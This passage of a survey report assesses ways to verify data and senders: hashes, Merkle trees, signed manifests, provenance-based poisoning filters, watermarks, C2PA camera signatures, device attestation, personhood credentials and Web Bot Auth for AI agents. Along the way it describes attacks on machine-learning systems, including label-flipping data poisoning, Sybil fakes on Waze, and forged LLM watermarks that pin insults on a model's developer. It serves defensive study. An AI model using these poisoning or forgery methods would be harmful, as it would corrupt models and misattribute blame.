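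OpenReview has already adopted several of the paper's recommendations. The strongest one requires reviewers to use the same account or email address they used to publish earlier papers, which ties them to that work. This excludes newcomers, so the paper suggests that established researchers vouch for them and face consequences if they vouch for an impostor. An identifier from ORCID, a widely used registry of researchers, would not be enough by itself, because ORCID doesn't verify identities or prevent duplicates. The paper also recommends that universities monitor extra email addresses and let outsiders check who owns them.

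### Fake cars on a traffic map

Waze is a navigation app that estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones and lets them report accidents and other hazards. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a controlled experiment in which university researchers tested the live service with phones simulated in software.

One slow-moving virtual car on an empty road was enough to make the app show a traffic jam. The result was the same on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia. If the jam made a detour look faster, the app automatically sent drivers that way.

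Real drivers moving at normal speed would contradict the false report, so the researchers also tested how the app combines conflicting data. They inferred that it gives extra weight to the larger group of cars. With three cars at 10 miles per hour and two at 65, the plain average is 32, but their formula gives about 19. Honest drivers lose much of their influence once fake cars outnumber them. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map while two fast ones simulated honest drivers.

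A simple program registered 1,000 Waze accounts in a day. Waze had added text-message verification, but older versions of its interface still allowed registration without it.

False hazard reports spread further than false traffic jams. Google Maps displayed invented accidents and roadworks from Waze within about two minutes, without verifying them. Google Maps users would see a report from a familiar company, which had passed on in good faith what a fake phone had sent.

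Such an attack would harm drivers who took an unnecessary detour and honest users whose data the app discounted. A false jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if no more cars came, or within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. Two users in a row could remove a false hazard by reporting that it wasn't there, although an attacker could send another virtual car to confirm it. To protect real drivers, the researchers chose remote roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 in the morning and stopped if anyone came near, which happened in two of the traffic tests.

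### Why incident reports can't give rates

Incident reports usually provide neither a count of cases nor a total to divide it by, so readers can't calculate a rate from them. Shah and colleagues found 94 false profiles on their platform, which supports more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, but they don't say how many profiles the staff examined. The 94 could be nearly all the impostors or a small fraction of them.

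The number of reported cases also depends on how thoroughly platforms investigate. These investigations took a lot of staff time, and Shah and colleagues know of no similar ones at other platforms. A platform that never investigates will report no false reviewers, however many it has. If it then hires investigators, the number of reported cases will rise even if the number of impostors falls.

Cases of framing are even harder to count, because the victim has to realise what happened and persuade someone else. Guilty sellers can also claim that a rival framed them. Amazon's records are more complete than any journalist's, but if an innocent seller has to confess to be reinstated, those records will wrongly list the seller as guilty. Successful appeals are not a reliable count either, because they include guilty sellers who wrote a good apology as well as innocent ones.

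The large measurements have proper denominators, but they count things that are easier to observe than forgery: reviewers with a common funder in the ERC-8004 figures, and published policies in the DMARC surveys. To estimate how often a platform punishes the wrong party, investigators would have to draw a random sample of penalties and re-examine each one, whether or not anyone had appealed. If ten of 500 sampled suspensions had fallen on innocent sellers, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. The investigators would need the platform's private records, and they would still miss any framing that left no trace.

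## Tests of techniques that verify data: hashes, signatures and provenance records

A hash list shows that a file is the same one the curator saw. Signatures and linked records can also show who vouched for a file and what it was made from. None of these techniques shows whether the data is harmful. That requires a separate test of the data's effect on the model.

### Hash lists and the pictures they discard

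The curator of a dataset made of web links can publish a hash of each picture beside its address. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises curators to do this and users to check every hash on download and discard any picture that doesn't match. The check defeats split-view poisoning, because a replaced picture has a different hash.

A strict hash check also discards a lot of harmless data, because the hash changes whenever a website resizes or recompresses a picture. In LAION-400M, where Carlini and colleagues found more than 170 million changed images and no sign of an attack, a strict check would have removed about two fifths of the dataset. The loss would also be uneven, because a site that recompresses all its pictures would lose all of them. A looser hash like COYO-700M's would keep more pictures but give less protection.

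Users can avoid causing mismatches themselves by checking the original file before resizing it. The NSA recommends storing each lasting edit, such as a resized or flipped copy, as a new entry with a note of the change. For edits made by websites, it suggests that curators periodically download the data again and inspect anything that has changed, which would be a very large job with 170 million changed pictures.

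### Signing each example with its label

A hash of a picture or an email doesn't cover its label. If someone changes an email's label from "spam" to "not spam", the email still matches its hash. Raff and colleagues propose signing each example together with its label, which prevents this. An attacker can then affect only new data.

Suppose a company signs its labelled examples every day and learns in June that a labeller hired on 1 March has been giving wrong answers. It can retrain on the examples signed before March, but only if it can tell when the tampering began. It also loses three months of the other labellers' honest work, unless each signed record includes the labeller's name.

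Raff and colleagues argued for this method but did not test it. One gap is that each signature covers a single example, so a missing example goes undetected. Someone with access to the storage could delete most of the spam about one product, and every remaining signature would still pass. To detect this, the operator has to sign the whole dataset.

### One signature for a whole dataset

A Merkle tree reduces a dataset to one short value that the curator can sign. With four records, it works like this:

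1. The curator hashes each record, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. The curator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. The curator hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, and signs it.

If someone changes the label in record 3, then h3, h34 and the root all change, and the signature no longer matches. Deleting a record changes the root too. A user who has only record 3 can check it without downloading the others by computing h3, combining it with h4 to get h34, and combining that with h12 to get the root. This takes two extra hashes for four records and 20 for a million.

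Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, combined a Merkle tree with signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The paper first demonstrates an attack on a small neural network that identifies vehicles by sound. The network learned from about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic, of which 84% were of cars and less than 3% of trucks. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car". Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of new truck recordings as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misidentifying every truck would have lowered overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack.

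In the proposed defence, each record in the tree contains a recording's identifier and label, and hashes of the audio and the features computed from it. The training software recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if the root doesn't match. Dahme chose quantum-resistant signatures because a dataset may stay in use for a decade or more. An attacker who could break today's signatures by then could forge records for old data.

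The paper gives no figures for how much time or storage the defence needs. Its evidence on the attack is also limited, because Dahme tested only one small network. The training data had only about 182 truck recordings, so the attack mislabelled about a quarter of them. The results also include a test with 192 mislabelled truck recordings, more than the training data contained, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

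Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company. The tree would not stop that attacker, because the labels would already be wrong when the curator computed the root. As Dahme notes, measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would reveal the mislabelling without cryptography.

### Manifests that link data to models

A manifest is a signed list that ties files to their hashes, makers and earlier versions. Stokes and colleagues designed a system called VAMP, which gives every dataset, program and model its own manifest. The main fields are:

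| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| ObjectID | The publisher's identifier for the file |
| MasterCopyLocator | The address of the master copy |
| EncodingInformation | The type of file |
| OriginManifestID | Links to the manifests of the files it came from |
| Copyright | A copyright notice |
| ObjectHash | A hash of the whole file |
| ChunkDigest | A list of hashes of successive pieces, for data that arrives in a stream |

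Suppose a hospital downloads a model that finds fractures in X-rays. A company made it by fine-tuning a public image model on its own collection of X-rays. The hospital's software could check it as follows:

1. It uses the company's public key to check the signature on the model's manifest.
2. It hashes the model file and compares the result with the ObjectHash field.
3. It follows the OriginManifestID links to the manifests of the public model and the X-ray collection.
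4. It checks the signatures on those manifests, each with its own signer's key, and then the files themselves.

The hospital may not be able to finish the last step. If the X-rays are private, it can check the signature on their manifest but can't hash the images.

The links also help after an attack. If the X-ray collection turns out to contain poisoned pictures, investigators can look for every model whose manifest links to it.

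However, a manifest records only what the signer declared. A company could train on a thousand extra pictures without listing them, and every check would still pass because nothing in the process repeats the training. Stokes and colleagues also assume that VAMP's computers and the certification authorities are secure. They add a public ledger that records the order in which manifests appeared, because a signer can set a computer's clock to any date. They built VAMP as a web service but report no tests of its speed or resistance to attack.

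### Testing each source's effect on the model

Provenance records can also help an operator find bad data that passed every signature check. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, grouped training data by its origin, such as the device that sent it, and then tested each group. For this, the operator needs some trusted, unpoisoned data.

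1. The operator trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one group.
2. If the model without the group does better on the trusted data, the operator removes that group for good.
3. The operator repeats this for every other group.

Testing whole groups of examples makes the effect of poisoned data easier to see than testing one example at a time, and needs far fewer training runs. In the main test, ten honest devices and two malicious ones sent points from a simple two-class artificial dataset. Without a defence, the poisoned data lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The filter began to help once it had 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing all the poisoned data. An older method that tests individual examples did poorly even with more trusted data.

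In a second test, the model had to distinguish handwritten 4s from 0s, and the filter was nearly perfect with 150 trusted examples. But the training set had only 120 examples, so an operator with that much trusted data could have trained the model on it directly.

The researchers also varied the share of malicious devices. These are the average accuracies when each device sent 50 examples:

| Malicious devices | No filter | With filter | All poison removed |
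|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 73% | 93% |
| 40% | 50% | 74% | 93% |
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

With 10% of devices malicious, the filter made the model slightly worse. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly removing a group can do a lot of damage, and the honest device that supplied it loses all its influence. Group size also matters. When each device sent 100 examples, the filter stopped helping once half of the devices were malicious.

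An operator without trusted data has to test the model on data that may itself contain poison. The researchers therefore split each group's data at random between training and test sets. When they assess a group, they remove its data from both sets so that a malicious source can't influence its own assessment. In one small simulation, removing the poison from the training set alone reduced measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the operator would have kept the malicious source. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers left a fuller evaluation for later work.

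Both versions assume that nobody can forge the provenance records. Baracaldo and colleagues did not test forged records, but the design suggests how the filter could fail. Suppose 12 devices send 100 examples each, and two of them send only poison. If the attacker can spread this poison evenly over all 12 device names, one example in six is poisoned in every group. Removing any one group leaves that share unchanged, so the comparison depends mostly on chance and the filter may delete honest data at random.

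The attacker could instead send 100 poisoned examples in the name of one honest device. The filter would probably remove the group as intended, which would protect the model. But it would also discard the device's 100 genuine examples, a misdirected penalty for its owner.

### Watermarks as weaker evidence of origin

A record in a separate file is easy to lose when someone copies the content. A watermark puts the evidence of origin in the content itself. *Reject and Report* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

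One common watermark for text divides a language model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens with a secret key. The software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens, and a detector with the key counts them. If half of the vocabulary is green, the detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4),

where T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of green ones. Ordinary text should have a z near 0. A text of 200 tokens with 143 green ones has a z of about 6.1, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

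A high z shows that something, not necessarily the model, favoured the green tokens. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for testing text watermarks, describes attackers who work out a watermark's rules and then write text that follows them. It treats this spoofing separately from attacks that remove a watermark, although both can use the same stolen rules.

A forger may not need to learn a watermark's rules. Designers make watermarks robust to small edits, so someone can change a text's meaning and leave the watermark in place. In *Bileve*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced a few words in a watermarked passage comparing people with cats so that it insulted women. The passage's z-score fell from 10.9 to 10.5, still above the detection threshold of 6, so a reader relying on the detector would have blamed the model's developer for the insult.

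Bileve adds a digital signature to the text:

1. The model writes 44 tokens. The software hashes them and signs the hash with the developer's private key, which gives a signature of 256 bits.
2. The software applies a one-bit hash to candidate tokens. For each of the next 256 tokens, it picks a likely candidate whose bit matches the next bit of the signature.
3. A fixed sequence of random numbers also influences every choice slightly, which leaves a statistical signal like that of an ordinary watermark.

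If the signature is valid, the detector attributes the text to the model. If the signature fails but the statistical signal is present, the text came from the model and someone has altered it. If both are missing, the text came from somewhere else. When a text has a valid signature but offensive content, the developer can test each part of it further to help show whether the model wrote the text or someone swapped in words that happened to fit the signature.

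Zhou and colleagues tested Bileve on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After random edits to 10% of the tokens, Bileve recognised at least 99.8% of the texts, with no false positives, while a scheme that used only a signature recognised none. Bileve's text was less predictable than ordinary watermarked text, which can be a sign of lower quality, but GPT-4 Turbo gave both the same average score on a question-answering task.

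The signature gives less protection than the one on a dataset. Because each later token carries only one bit, about half of possible replacements would leave the signature valid. Detecting those replacements depends on the statistical test, which the researchers demonstrated on one example. Anyone who checks a text also needs the sequence of random numbers, so a forger could presumably use that sequence to imitate the statistical signal. The detector would then report the forgery as an altered text from the model.

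Image watermarks can also be easy to forge. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues forged them from a single watermarked picture, without knowing how the watermarking system worked (*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, 2025). *CSGuard* (2026) describes an attack on watermarks placed in the random noise from which an image model starts. The attacker recovers the noise behind another user's picture and generates a harmful picture from it, which the detector then wrongly attributes to that user.

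According to *MetaSeal* (2025), a watermark that doesn't depend on a picture's content is especially easy to move to another picture, so the paper proposes tying the watermark to the content cryptographically. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) analyses how forgers have to balance copying the watermark against distorting the noise that carries it. *Reject and Report* points out that a watermark's owner usually doesn't know that anyone is forging it, and proposes a watermark that reveals such attempts. The owner could then investigate or change keys.

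### A valid signature on a false picture

The main objection to signing data is that a valid signature can cover false data. Nikon's Z6 III camera provided a clear example in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon released software that let the camera sign photos under C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records to media files. These records, often called content credentials, show where a file came from and how people edited it.

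Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he first got the camera to sign a photo taken with a camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The camera signed the false picture with its own key, so he didn't need to steal a key or forge a signature.

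Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature. Photographers who had done nothing wrong were also told that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. Nikon probably had no better option, since the credentials alone would not show which pictures had exploited the flaw.

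The revocation was also incomplete. A camera could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service, and Nikon's manual says that such a camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid. The programs people used to check credentials did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug picture still passed. It failed when Horshack turned on the revocation check, which he asked the developers of one program to make the default. Anyone who filters training data by signature needs the same check, or the filter will accept data signed with revoked certificates.

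Nikon's service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Other manufacturers have added checks on what is in front of the camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat picture on a screen. Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. The check makes it harder to pass off a photo of a screen, but a staged scene could still pass because it is also three-dimensional.

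### Official guidance and current practice

In May 2025, NSA and its partners published guidance on AI data. Besides hash lists, it recommends quantum-resistant signatures on the datasets used for training, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. The original version should carry a signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Organisations should check the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stop and audit the whole database. NSA also suggests requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data.

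The advice is weaker for text and pictures collected by crawling the web, because there is no curated version to hash. NSA suggests that developers might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This check assumes that the sites have different owners, so a Sybil attacker with enough domains could pass it. NSA advises organisations that can't examine such data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

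A second set of guidance followed in March 2026, when Australia's cybersecurity agency published revised advice on AI supply chains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists partner agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision recommends quarantining and testing AI data before fully adopting it. Quarantining and testing complement signatures, which give little protection against new bad data. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* explains that the guidance leaves organisations to decide which measures to prioritise.

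It is unclear how many developers follow this advice, and nobody appears to have published a figure for how much training data has a usable signature. The closest evidence is Carlini and colleagues' count of image datasets with hashes, but hashes don't show who published the data.

Probably only a small share of training data has usable signatures. Developers train large language models mainly on crawled web pages, which rarely come with a signature that could be checked years later. Signed pictures can also lose their credentials before anyone collects them. Digital Camera World reports that Sony's service includes protection against social media platforms that strip credentials from uploaded files. A developer who collected pictures from such a platform would find many without credentials, including some that honest photographers had signed.

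## Tests of techniques that verify senders: keys, devices and people

A file's signature stays valid however many times people copy the file. This suits datasets but is a weakness for live messages, because anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again. A system that takes in readings, votes or requests as they arrive needs evidence that the named source is sending them now.

### Challenge and response

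The usual method is to make the sender sign something new each time. In the flood-forecasting example, it would work like this:

1. A river gauge connects to the service and gives its name.
2. The service replies with a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The gauge signs the number together with its reading.
4. The service checks the signature with the gauge's public key and confirms that the number is the one it just sent. It never accepts that number again.

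If an attacker records Monday's message and resends it on Tuesday, the check fails because the signature covers Monday's challenge number. The signature also has to cover the reading, or someone who controls the connection could let the gauge answer the challenge and then substitute a false reading. Autograph's handshake used a similar idea without keys.

Each challenge adds a delay, so some systems put an expiry time on signatures instead. One is Web Bot Auth, a standard under development for programs that visit websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in the September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A signature must cover the website's name but doesn't have to cover the page or the content of the request. If it covers only the name, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature for a different page on the same site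 until it expires. A website may ask for a signature on a fresh random value, but the draft doesn't require this. A blog guide, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, doesn't check such values and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

### Certificates and stolen keys

A correct answer to a challenge shows only that the sender has a particular key, so the receiver also needs a certificate to tie that key to a name. Before issuing one, the certification authority makes the key's owner prove that they control the name. It also gives the certificate an expiry date.

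Web Bot Auth ties keys to names less directly, through a web address where an agent's operator publishes its public keys. Each signed request gives that address. The receiving website fetches the keys over an encrypted connection, so the address's certificate authenticates them. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could publish new keys there and benefit from its reputation. Meunier and Major say a valid signature doesn't show that the address still belongs to the party people associate with it.

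A careless key lookup can also get an innocent party blamed. An attacker publishes a key at their own address, and a shop's server fetches and stores it. The attacker then signs abusive requests with this key but gives a search company's address as the source. If the server looks up the key without checking which address it came from, the signature passes and the shop blocks the search company. The company can't detect or stop this, because the server never contacts it. The draft therefore requires receivers to look up the address and key together.

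If someone steals a key, its owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, which means announcing that it is no longer valid. This works only if receivers check for revocations, and many programs did not when Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates. Web Bot Auth has no revocation. The owner removes the stolen key from the web address, but receivers keep accepting it until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

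If a thief copies a gauge's key on 1 June, the owner notices on 10 June and the service's copy expires on 11 June, the thief can answer every challenge correctly and send readings in the gauge's name for ten days.

### Which past input to discard

If the service knows when it received each of the gauge's past readings, it can discard those from 1 June onwards and keep the earlier ones. It can also restore the gauge's reputation weight to its value on 31 May, which cancels the misdirected penalty. Without dates, it would have to discard the gauge's whole history or keep the forgeries.

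The date has to come from someone other than the signer, because a thief with the key can write any date in a message and sign it. The service can use its own log of arrivals. If the data passes through other hands first, the sender can use a timestamping service:

1. The sender computes a hash of the signed reading and sends it to the timestamping service.
2. That service adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back.
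3. Anyone who later receives the reading can check that it existed by that time.

Someone who steals the key in June can't get a timestamp from May, so readings timestamped in May remain trustworthy. The public ledger that Stokes and colleagues proposed for manifests serves a similar purpose.

As with Raff and colleagues' signed examples, the operator has to know when the tampering began, and the owner of a stolen key may not know. A dishonest owner could also send bad readings and then claim that someone had stolen the key. Timestamps can't settle that dispute, because they show when someone used the key but not who used it. An operator could require owners to report thefts promptly, but this could penalise honest owners who notice late.

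### Checking the device

Device attestation gives the operator evidence about the hardware and software behind a message. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip and certifies the matching public key. When a server sends a challenge, the chip signs it together with a hash of the device's software. The server checks the certificate and compares the hash with those of approved programs.

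*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google production system that trained models on Android phones, including one for a phone keyboard. The researchers wanted people to take part anonymously, so they couldn't ask for a user account. They instead used Android's attestation service to admit only genuine devices running the genuine app, which they said gave "some protection" against poisoning from compromised phones. A later system, *Project Florida* (2023), also requires a device to pass attestation before it joins a training task, and accepts checks from Google and Huawei.

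More recent accounts put more emphasis on attestation in the other direction, where phones check the server. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a deployed system whose operator publishes the server's code for inspection. Each phone confirms that the protected part of the server is running that code before sending any data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a prototype in which phones encrypt their data so that only approved programs can process it. Both designs protect the people who supply data, but neither lets the operator check whether the data is true.

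Attesting the phones doesn't show that either, because a genuine device can receive false input. If someone lowers a river gauge into a bucket of water, the gauge will measure the water in the bucket and still sign the reading correctly. Bonawitz and colleagues described content farms that use unmodified phones to steer a model, and left the problem unsolved. Attestation could have stopped the simulated phones that created traffic jams on Waze, but not a person driving slowly with several real phones in the car.

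Attestation can also exclude honest people, such as those who have replaced their phone's operating system. And if each message reveals which chip signed it, the server can track the device. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) addresses the tracking problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An authority certifies each sensor's public key. The sensor's software then proves that it has a valid certificate without showing the certificate or the key, and registers a "handle", a value computed from the key that doesn't reveal it. An operator could keep a reputation weight for each handle without knowing which device it belonged to.

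### One person, many valid keys

Someone with fifty genuine phones can pass fifty attestation checks. Douceur's result implies that a large network can't rule this out without some central authority, so in practice designers choose which authority to rely on and which costs to accept.

The most direct approach is to ask for identity documents, but this takes away people's anonymity and excludes anyone without papers. It may also be getting easier to defeat. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, which develops a rival technology, says forgers have in some cases taken less than 12 months to overcome new checks, including tests that a live person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports his remarks.

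Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to show that an account belongs to a real person while protecting that person's privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the service that the user wants to join. One way to build this is as follows:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by scanning an iris. It then signs a secret value stored on the applicant's phone.
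2. When the person joins a service, the phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a pseudonym.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the secret behind it.
4. If the person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the service refuses. Other services see different pseudonyms, so they can't use them to match their records.

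This largely answers the objection about anonymity where services are concerned, but the issuer may still hold sensitive data, such as an iris scan.

Coverage is a bigger problem. According to Sada, World ID, the credential from Tools for Humanity, has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. A service that required it would exclude about 199 of every 200 people in the world. Other designs avoid iris scans but exclude different people. The Idena blockchain tests participants to show that they are human and unique. Prost mentions "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person to prove that they are distinct. These would exclude anyone who couldn't attend.

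People can also rent or sell their credentials. The system doesn't prevent this, but it limits each person to one credential. At $5 each, renting credentials for the 2,060 accounts in Huang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena estimate would cost $10,300. That might deter a hobbyist but probably not a company promoting a model.

These credentials also depend entirely on the issuer. A dishonest issuer could create thousands of extra credentials, and services would struggle to notice because the proofs hide who holds them. It could also unfairly refuse someone. Accepting credentials from five issuers would reduce this dependence, but would let one person open up to five accounts. Wrongful bans would also do more harm, since the victim couldn't return under a new name.

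A service can instead require a deposit or some computing time for each account. This needs no issuer and preserves anonymity, but a requirement high enough to deter a rich attacker may exclude a poor participant. Computing puzzles and CAPTCHAs don't reliably exclude automated visitors. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that some AI agents passed every check they tried. Where a larger deposit brings more influence, attackers can buy it. Prost gives the example of Steemit, a social network where a vote's weight grows with the voter's stake and many bots vote other people's posts down. If a service confiscates deposits for bad conduct, an impersonator can also make a victim lose money by misbehaving in the victim's name.

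Trust graphs use existing relationships as the scarce resource. SybilRank, for example, starts from accounts known to be honest and follows short random paths through the network of friendships. Fake accounts should be hard to reach because few honest people befriend them. But honest newcomers also have few friends, and Prost cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat such methods.

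### Rating providers by payments

Payments are harder to fake than friendships, as long as the money goes to someone the attacker doesn't control. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to rate companies that sell services to AI agents. The researchers worked at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied.

The data covers purchases made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a system in which a website lists a price and the buyer's program responds with a signed payment. In that period, 162,882 buyers made 66.1 million payments to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

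Anduin applies the max-flow method to payments, with each buyer as the trusted starting point for its own ratings. The pipes run from the buyer to the providers it already pays, from those providers to their other customers, and from those customers to the new provider. Each pipe's capacity is the amount paid. Here is a small example:

| | Paid to translator | Paid to map service | Paid to new provider |
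|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $4 | $3 | – |
| Customer 1 | $8 | – | $8 |
| Customer 2 | $1 | – | $1 |
| Customer 3 | – | $1 | $5 |

Customers 1 and 2 could carry $9 from the translator to the new provider, but the buyer's pipe to the translator holds only $4, so $4 gets through. On the other route, customer 3 paid the map service only $1, so $1 gets through. The new provider's score is the sum of the two, 5.

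Now an attacker sets up a rival provider and has 1,000 fake customers pay it $10 each. The attacker gets this money back, apart from fees. The rival's score stays at zero because none of the fake customers has paid the translator or the map service. To match the score of 5, the fake customers have to pay those two services a total of at least $5, which the attacker doesn't get back. Splitting the $5 among more accounts doesn't raise the score. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker's provider can never score more than the attacker has paid to the buyer's existing providers.

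Under this rule, no provider can score more than the buyer has spent, which is $7 in the example. In the real data, plain max-flow left providers tied for 78% of the buyers tested. The researchers therefore designed an amplified version, which multiplies the capacity of each of the buyer's pipes by the number of customers who have paid both that service and the new provider. In the example, two customers link the translator to the new provider, so the buyer's $4 pipe grows to $8, the score rises from 5 to 9, and an attacker has to spend $9 to match it.

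To test the ratings, the researchers took the 90 days of payments up to 21 June and looked at which provider each buyer next paid for the first time. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid an established provider for the first time in the following 30 days. The researchers checked how often each method ranked that provider first, out of an average of about 381 candidates. They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to be ranked first for all 813 buyers.

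| Method | Ranked the buyer's choice first | Cost of attack | Share of the buyers' total spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Plain max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Amplified max-flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation method, here counts how many customers of the buyer's existing providers have also paid the new one. The amplified version predicted buyers' choices about as well but cost 23 times as much to attack. When providers are ranked by their total number of customers, an attacker could get into the top 25 for $310. First place looks secure only because one provider had so many customers.

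The figure of 20% overstates how well large buyers are protected. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could come first in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. If the attacker then won even 5% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days, it would receive about $630.

The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the buyer's existing providers. An attacker who ran a cheap, honest translation service could pay it through fake customers, get the money back and raise the score of a second, dishonest service for little more than the fees. The cost estimates treat payments to honest providers as a complete loss, but the attacker receives the services, so an attacker who needed translations anyway would lose less.

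Anduin counts only payments, so nobody can use forged complaints to lower a rival's score, but it also can't record real ones. About half of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, and some of those buyers may have left because the service was bad. New buyers get no ratings until they have paid someone. All the attacks were simulations on past data, so the study doesn't show how real attackers would respond.

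### AI agents on ordinary websites

Many websites still identify automated visitors by the name they give. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* described a dispute in which Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, partly because it didn't identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include a line of text in their requests, but any program can copy it.

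Web Bot Auth replaces the line of text with a signature, and some companies already use it. On 4 May, Google (2026) published instructions for checking its agents' signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs only some requests, so websites should keep checking internet addresses too. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* says the company's network already verifies these signatures for customers. Cloudflare also uses them in its programme for verified bots and agents.

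| System | What it identifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator, through a web address | Draft standard, in partial use |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) agent identities | An individual program running on AWS | Preview |
| AgentKit | A unique person behind an agent | Beta version announced in March |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | A session, an account or a unique person | Proposal |

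The AWS system uses attestation to distinguish agents that share the same access rights, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AgentKit lets people lend their World ID to an agent. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes World as saying it built AgentKit because a few people on Moltbook used large numbers of agents to distort engagement figures.

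A valid Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show that an agent is harmless or that its user authorised a purchase. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that the signature doesn't even show that a language model is taking part, just as a correct password doesn't show that a human typed it. A missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent, since most requests are unsigned.

Signed web requests can involve a similar dependence on an issuer. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that anyone can sign requests, but an operator has to apply to Cloudflare, satisfy its policies and send enough traffic to get the trusted status that many websites rely on. Small operators could therefore have valid signatures and still lack access.

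A signature that identifies only the operator can also misdirect penalties. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites see the agent but not the people it acts for. In its example, which Biometric Update retells, an assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. One uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank can't tell the clients apart, so it bans Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

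Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation in November 2026 to fix this. A website would choose how much identification to require:

- none, so that it can judge only the agent
- a session identifier, which lets it block one session without affecting the agent's other users
- an account identifier, which stays the same from one session to the next
- a unique identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID, for high-risk actions

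Operators would have to act on websites' reports about abusive users. Cloudflare is already testing a related feature that lets a website block one user's account, identified by a hash, without blocking the agent. The two companies have given no timetable for the rest.

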